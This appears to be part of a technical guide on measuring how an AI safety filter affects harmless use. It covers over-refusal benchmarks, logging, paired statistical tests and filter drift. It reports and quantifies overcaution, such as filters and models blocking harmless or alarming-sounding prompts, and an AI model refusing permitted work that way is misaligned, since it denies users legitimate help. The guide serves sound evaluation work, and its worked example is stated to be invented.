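Each category needs harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look alarming.

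| Category | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless but alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | How to injure a neighbour | The rules of judo | How to kill a frozen program |
| Self-harm | A request for encouragement to self-injure | How to sleep better | How nurses screen patients for suicide risk |
| Supply-chain advice | A package that secretly copies passwords | A package that reads spreadsheets | How to tell whether a package contains malware |

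A test that uses only ordinary prompts can miss over-blocking. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against jailbreaks refused fewer than 1% of standard reasoning, mathematics and programming questions on average, but they raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look unsafe by about 8 and 16 percentage points.

Those alarming prompts came from *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Bocconi University gives "killing time" and "gutting a fish" as examples of wording that misled models. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. *XSTest* concluded that models were reacting too strongly to particular words. The set may now be too easy for the best models, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language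 Models* (2025).

OR-Bench is much larger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes it as 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models often refuse, with a smaller set of hard ones. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, so a model can't get a good result by answering everything. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that in OR-Bench's original test of 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

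Several newer sets fill gaps in these two:

- FalseReject covers 44 safety categories.
- FORTRESS pairs hostile prompts with harmless counterparts on weapons, political violence and other crimes.
- *ORFuzz* (2025) reports a user study that found serious flaws in earlier over-refusal sets. It offers 1,855 new prompts, of which ten models refused 63.56% on average.
- RefusalBench has 47 groups of three biology prompts. The task stays the same within each group, but the target protein comes from a human, a dangerous germ, or a source on official lists of toxins and high-risk agents.

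RefusalBench suits filter tests especially well because a filter that blocks all three versions of a request is probably reacting to the field of work rather than the danger. The ORFuzz prompts help find weak spots, but their refusal rate can't predict the rate in ordinary use, because they came from a search for prompts that models refuse.

Testers can also run these sets directly through a filter. *PGuard* (2026) ran XSTest and OR-Bench through several versions of a new filter, which flagged about 6% to 15% of the harmless queries. On real harmless text traffic, the versions flagged about 4% to 5%. A tester who wants to know how often the filter will block customers therefore also needs a sample of their own traffic.

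Another weakness of public prompts is that the vendor may have trained the filter on them. Writing some new prompts in each category is an easy way to check.

### What to log for each request

The log should have one row for each answer, not each call. When a program asks Azure for several answers in one call and the filter blocks one, only that answer carries the `content_filter` marker.

| Record | Reason |
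|---|---|
| The text the user received | Flagged text can still get through |
| The filter's verdict, category and severity, for prompt and answer | Shows which check caused a block |
| Every model that worked on the answer | Reveals fallback |
| Status code and error message | Separates a block from a failed call |
| Time, prompt number and attempt number | Lets the tester match results and spot updates |

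The tester should rerun failed calls and report how many there were. The tester should also rerun and count answers that Azure returned with a `content_filter_error`, because the filter never checked them. Weidener and colleagues lost 6 of 13,395 results to timeouts, reported the loss, and checked that it followed no pattern.

The log must also record the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published results usually add the two together, even though a filter's fixed block message makes them easy to separate.

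RefusalBench shows how misleading the total can be. Four Anthropic models refused all 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse, on all five attempts at each. All 300 refusals came back marked as filtered content. The perfect score therefore describes Anthropic's service and gives no evidence of how the models would have responded without the filter.

Automatic graders can also fail to return a grade. Hu and colleagues counted a missing harm grade as harmful and a missing relevance grade as not useful, so missing grades could not improve their results. This is a sensible default if the tester also reports how many grades were missing.

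### Replaying stored answers through the filter

In a *replay*, the tester collects the model's answers once without the filter, then sends the stored prompts and answers to the filter. The tester uses the filter's verdicts to work out what each user would have seen. Hu and colleagues used this design to compare filter positions.

Replay isolates the filter's decisions because the answers can't change between conditions. It also reduces the effect of grading errors, because an answer wrongly marked as harmful gets the same grade with and without the filter.

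A simpler test runs the filter alone on labelled text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 filters this way, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, and reported how many harmful texts each caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters separately on prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers. At all three stages, Google's ShieldGemma filters and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. Such tests measure a filter's error rates, but a tester needs the model's actual answers to work out what its users lose.

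Replay doesn't show what happens after a flag, such as what a fallback model would have written or what an agent would have done next. It can also give the wrong verdict if the live filter checks files, search results or half-finished answers that the tester didn't store.

### Running both systems live

In a live test, the tester sends every prompt to both complete systems several times. This catches fallback, rewriting, outages and delays and, unlike the other design, shows how a filter affects an agent.

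For agents, the tester should compare whole tasks. Every run should start from an identical copy of the files and tools. The tester should inspect that copy afterwards, because an agent that was blocked halfway may have left files half edited or a test email unsent.

| Effect | Replay | Live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter hides a harmless answer | Measures it on identical answers | Measures it, mixed with random variation |
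| Content of the hidden answer | Available | Usually unavailable |
| Answer from a fallback model | Misses it | Catches it |
| Agent stops partway | Misses it | Catches it |
| User rewords a blocked question | Misses it | Catches it only if the test includes follow-up turns |

Live runs cost more and need more repetitions because the model's answers vary. It is practical to replay everything first, then run a smaller set live. If the live loss on that set is clearly larger than the replay predicts, the extra loss must come from something replay leaves out, such as a poor fallback answer.

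### The paired test on 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 supply-chain prompts to the bare model and the filtered system. The bare model fails on 58 and the filtered system on 69. These failure rates, 5.8% and 6.9%, match those in the DeepSeek-R1 test on Azure, but here the tester can compare the two results for each prompt.

*McNemar's test* uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the filter has no effect, a changed result is as likely to be a new failure as a new pass, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability (p) of a split at least this uneven in either direction. With b newly failed and c newly passed prompts, and b larger than c, the exact value is

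$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

The same rise of 11 failures can be strong or weak evidence:

| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 929 | 902 |
| Failed both times | 56 | 29 |
| Newly failed | 13 | 40 |
| Newly passed | 2 | 29 |
| Exact p | 0.007 | 0.23 |

In the first column, p is 2 × (105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 32,768, or about 0.007. This means a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen by luck only about 7 times in 1,000. A split of 40 to 29 could easily happen by luck. Someone who saw only the two failure rates couldn't tell these cases apart, and a test that treated the runs as unrelated groups would give a p of about 0.3 for both.

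The calculation takes one line of Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare two language models. Hu and colleagues also used the exact test to compare output filtering with input filtering. In their comparison, 498 requests had a useful outcome only with output filtering and 25 only with input filtering.

A few changed results can be enough evidence of a difference if most of them go in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight changes in one direction and one in the other, for which p is about 0.04. But with five changes or fewer, p can't fall below 0.06 even if every change is a new failure.

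The tester should choose the exact test before seeing the data, because an approximate version can lead to a different conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

### How large the loss is, and when to claim there is none

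A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect, so the report also needs a confidence interval. With N prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the change in the failure rate is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

For 13 against 2, the interval runs from a rise of 0.3 to 1.9 points. For 40 against 29, it runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.7. This formula is unreliable when very few results change. Newcombe's method for paired proportions is safer, and *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports it alongside the exact test.

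The 40-to-29 result doesn't show that the filter is harmless, since a rise of 2.7 points would be a serious loss. To claim "no loss", the tester must set a *margin* before the run, which is the largest rise that would be acceptable. The claim is justified only if the top of the interval is below the margin.

Both examples fail with a margin of 1 point, but the 13-to-2 result passes with a margin of 2 points, even though the filter made the system slightly worse. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose whichever verdict suits them. The margin should depend on the category, since one extra blocked joke in 100 may be tolerable but one missing crisis message in 100 probably isn't.

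The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how many results change:

| Goal, with an 80% chance of success | 1.5% of results change | 6.9% of results change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise of 1.1 points | About 960 prompts | About 4,500 prompts |
| Show that any rise is under 1 point, when there is none | About 1,200 prompts | About 5,400 prompts |

Without pairing, detecting that rise would take about 7,700 prompts in each condition. Kotawala found a similar reduction in 40 comparisons of real models, where pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a little more than half. A pilot run of a few hundred prompts gives a rough idea of which column applies.

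### Many categories, repeated answers and related prompts

The simplest correction for testing many categories, *Bonferroni*, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With eight categories, the limit becomes 0.00625, so the 13-to-2 result, whose p-value is 0.0074, is narrowly not significant.

*Holm's method* is less strict and gives the same protection. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next with 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If two other categories had already passed, the supply-chain result would be compared with 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083, and would pass too. If the tester had named supply-chain advice in advance as the one main question, that result would need no correction. The tester has to choose the correction method and any main question before anyone sees the results.

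Repeated attempts at a prompt aren't independent, so the tester has to combine them into one result. Weidener and colleagues made five attempts at each prompt and recorded the most common result. This method makes the analysis easy but can hide a change. If the model fails a prompt once in five attempts without the filter and twice with it, the most common result is a pass in both cases.

It is better to record the share of failures for each prompt with and without the filter, then average the differences. For scores like these, Kotawala recommends using a *bootstrap* to find the confidence interval. A computer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

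A useful control is to run the bare model twice on the same prompts and compare the results. If about 30 prompts change in each direction between those runs, most of the changes in a 40-to-29 result are ordinary variation.

The *design effect* estimates how much information a test loses when prompts from one template fail together:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)r$$

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and r measures how alike the changes within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates of ten, and r is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 530 independent ones. The interval for the 13-to-2 result widens to 0.1 to 2.1 points, which barely excludes zero.

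The effect can be far larger. Kotawala examined two models that were 6.6 points apart on a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. By his calculation, confirming the gap would take 13,621 questions, more than the set contains, when the grouping by subject is taken into account, and 432 when it is ignored. A tester can account for such grouping by having the bootstrap draw whole templates or subjects instead of single prompts.

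### Tracing a loss to its cause

The tester should start by reading every newly failed prompt beside its log entry. In the invented example, the 13 might look like this:

| Log entry | Newly failed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt for violence | 7 | Loosen the violence threshold |
| Filter blocked the prompt as a jailbreak | 3 | Switch off the jailbreak check |
| No flag, but a different answer | 2 | Run the prompt ten more times in each condition |
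| No flag and the same answer, but a different grade | 1 | Ask a person to grade it |

A filter that only blocks can't have caused the last three, because it let those prompts and answers through. It did cause the other ten, and the tester doesn't need a significance test to establish that, only to estimate how often it would happen on similar prompts. Here the estimate is about 1%, with an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. The tester should examine the two newly passed prompts just as closely, so that the check doesn't remove errors in one direction only.

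Next, the tester changes one filter category at a time and reruns the affected prompts. If the violence classifier caused the seven blocks, loosening only its threshold should unblock those seven prompts and leave the three jailbreak blocks in place. Some texts trigger two categories, as a psychiatric transcript might for violence and self-harm. Loosening either category alone leaves these texts blocked, so the tester must also try loosening both together.

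Testers can get further evidence by changing the filter's threshold in steps. When the filter blocks only high-severity text, the model should again answer prompts that the filter rates medium. If a drop in performance stays the same at every threshold, the cause is probably a yes-or-no check, a fallback rule or something outside the filter.

Rerunning only the newly failed prompts with the filter on can mislead. Some failed by chance and will pass the second time, which looks like an improvement even if nothing changed. The tester should therefore rerun the prompts both with and without the filter, and confirm the suspected cause on new prompts of the same kind.

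People also need to check the automatic grades. Weidener and colleagues compared a simple phrase-matching classifier with a panel of three AI judges on 150 prompts, and the two methods agreed on 97.3% of them. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed. If a grader made independent errors at the 2.7% disagreement rate in a live test, it would mislabel about 27 answers in 1,000, which is more than the 15 changed results in the first example.

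The sample for human checking should include every changed result, plus a random selection of the rest from both conditions. Reviewers shouldn't know which condition an answer came from. The sample must also contain enough harmful answers to test whether the automatic grader detects them. Hu and colleagues couldn't test this because they found no harmful answers in their human check of 117 rewrites.

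### When the vendor will not switch the filter off

Most testers can't get the bare model from the vendor. The alternatives all weaken the comparison, though in different ways.

| Option | What it gives | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate-only mode | The filter's verdict on every live request, with nothing hidden | Fallback, later turns and stopped agents |
| Approved access without the filter | A full live comparison | Whether other protections stayed on |
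| The same open weights on another host | Bare-model answers without the vendor's permission | Whether the hosting changed the answers |
| The loosest available setting | The effect of moving from loose to strict | Anything that the loose setting still blocks |

Annotate-only mode is nearly as good as a replay, because one run shows both what the model wrote and what the filter would have done. But on Azure this mode requires Microsoft's approval, so the vendor decides who can run the test, and few outsiders can repeat it.

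Anyone can download the weights of open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which removes that obstacle. But two hosts rarely run a model identically. One may use compressed weights, a hidden system prompt or a lower limit on answer length. To check for such differences, the tester can give both hosts a few hundred questions that no filter should flag, such as arithmetic problems. If the scores differ on these questions, hosting explains at least part of any gap on others.

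A tester can also avoid comparing hosts by generating the answers on their own machines, then running them through the vendor's filter. Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind Azure's filter, rates stored text, and Hu and colleagues used it this way. The filter attached to a deployed model may have different settings from the standalone service, so the tester should send a few dozen texts through both and compare the ratings.

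Any Azure customer can use the loosest filter setting. If the service returns severity ratings for the text it lets through, the tester can work out what the default setting would have blocked. The tester still can't see text that the filter rates high, which matters little for ordinary questions but a lot for tests on violent extremism.

A tester may be unable to make this comparison if a model is closed and customers can't adjust its filter. The tester can still count blocks and fallbacks on harmless prompts. That measures how often the filter interferes, but not how good the missing answers would have been.

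### Filters that change without notice

A comparison describes the filter only as it was on the day of the test, because its ratings can change later. In January 2026, Azure customer jaehyung1.lee reported such a change for requests written in Korean (*Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, 2026). One asked for the latest technology news, and another for news about Yemen. The customer wrote that the filter had blocked both as high-severity violence but now rated them low severity and let them through, although nobody had changed the settings.

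A Microsoft moderator replied a week later with filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts as intended, and noted that the customer considered the case resolved. The moderator didn't say whether the classifier had changed. A different threshold shouldn't turn a high rating into a low one, so the classifier plausibly changed, but the customer's program might also have sent slightly different text. If the classifier changed, it probably improved, because a request for technology news isn't violent.

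The customer posted only the current response. A record of the earlier ratings, with the exact text sent, would have shown whether the same input got a different rating.

A company can create that record by sending a fixed set of stored prompts and answers to the filter on a schedule, such as weekly. The answers are stored because new ones would also vary with the model. The set should include many borderline texts, because their ratings are likely to change first. If an update changes the verdict on 1% of borderline texts, a set of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict changed.

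Sending the set twice on the same day shows whether the filter always rates the same text identically. If it does, a single changed rating the following week proves, without any statistics, that the filter or its settings changed. If ratings vary from run to run, the tester can use the paired test, but 52 weekly tests at the 5% level would have about a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Statistical limits designed for repeated checking avoid this, but in Kotawala's largest example they roughly doubled the number of prompts needed.

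When the fixed set shows that the filter has changed, the company should repeat the full comparison, because its earlier results were for the old filter.

### A one-page report

The table below uses the invented 13-to-2 example. A tester should fill in one table for each category and keep the three kinds of prompt separate.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, host, system prompt, sampling settings | Model X, version of 1 March, no system prompt, temperature 0.7 |
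| Filter | Position, thresholds, other checks, action after a flag | Prompts and answers, medium, jailbreak check on, blocks |
| Design | Replay or live, dates, attempts per prompt | Live, 3–5 March, one attempt |
| Prompts | Number, kind, source, number of templates | 1,000 harmless supply-chain questions, newly written, no shared templates |
| Outcomes without the filter | Passes, failures, failed calls | 942, 58, 0 after reruns |
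| Outcomes with the filter | Passes, failures, blocks among the failures, failed calls | 931, 69, 10, 0 after reruns |
| Changed results | Newly failed, newly passed, exact p | 13, 2, 0.007 |
| Size of the change | Difference with 95% interval | Rise of 1.1 points (0.3 to 1.9) |
| Correction | Number of categories, method, result | Eight, Bonferroni, misses the limit of 0.00625 |
| Margin | Limit set before the run, and whether the result meets it | 1 point, not met |
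| Grading | Scoring rules, grader, agreement with people | Blocks count as failures; automatic; 194 of 200 |
| Causes | Log entries for newly failed prompts | 7 violence blocks, 3 jailbreak blocks, 3 without a flag |
| Filter stability | Changed ratings on the fixed set during the test | 0 of 300 |
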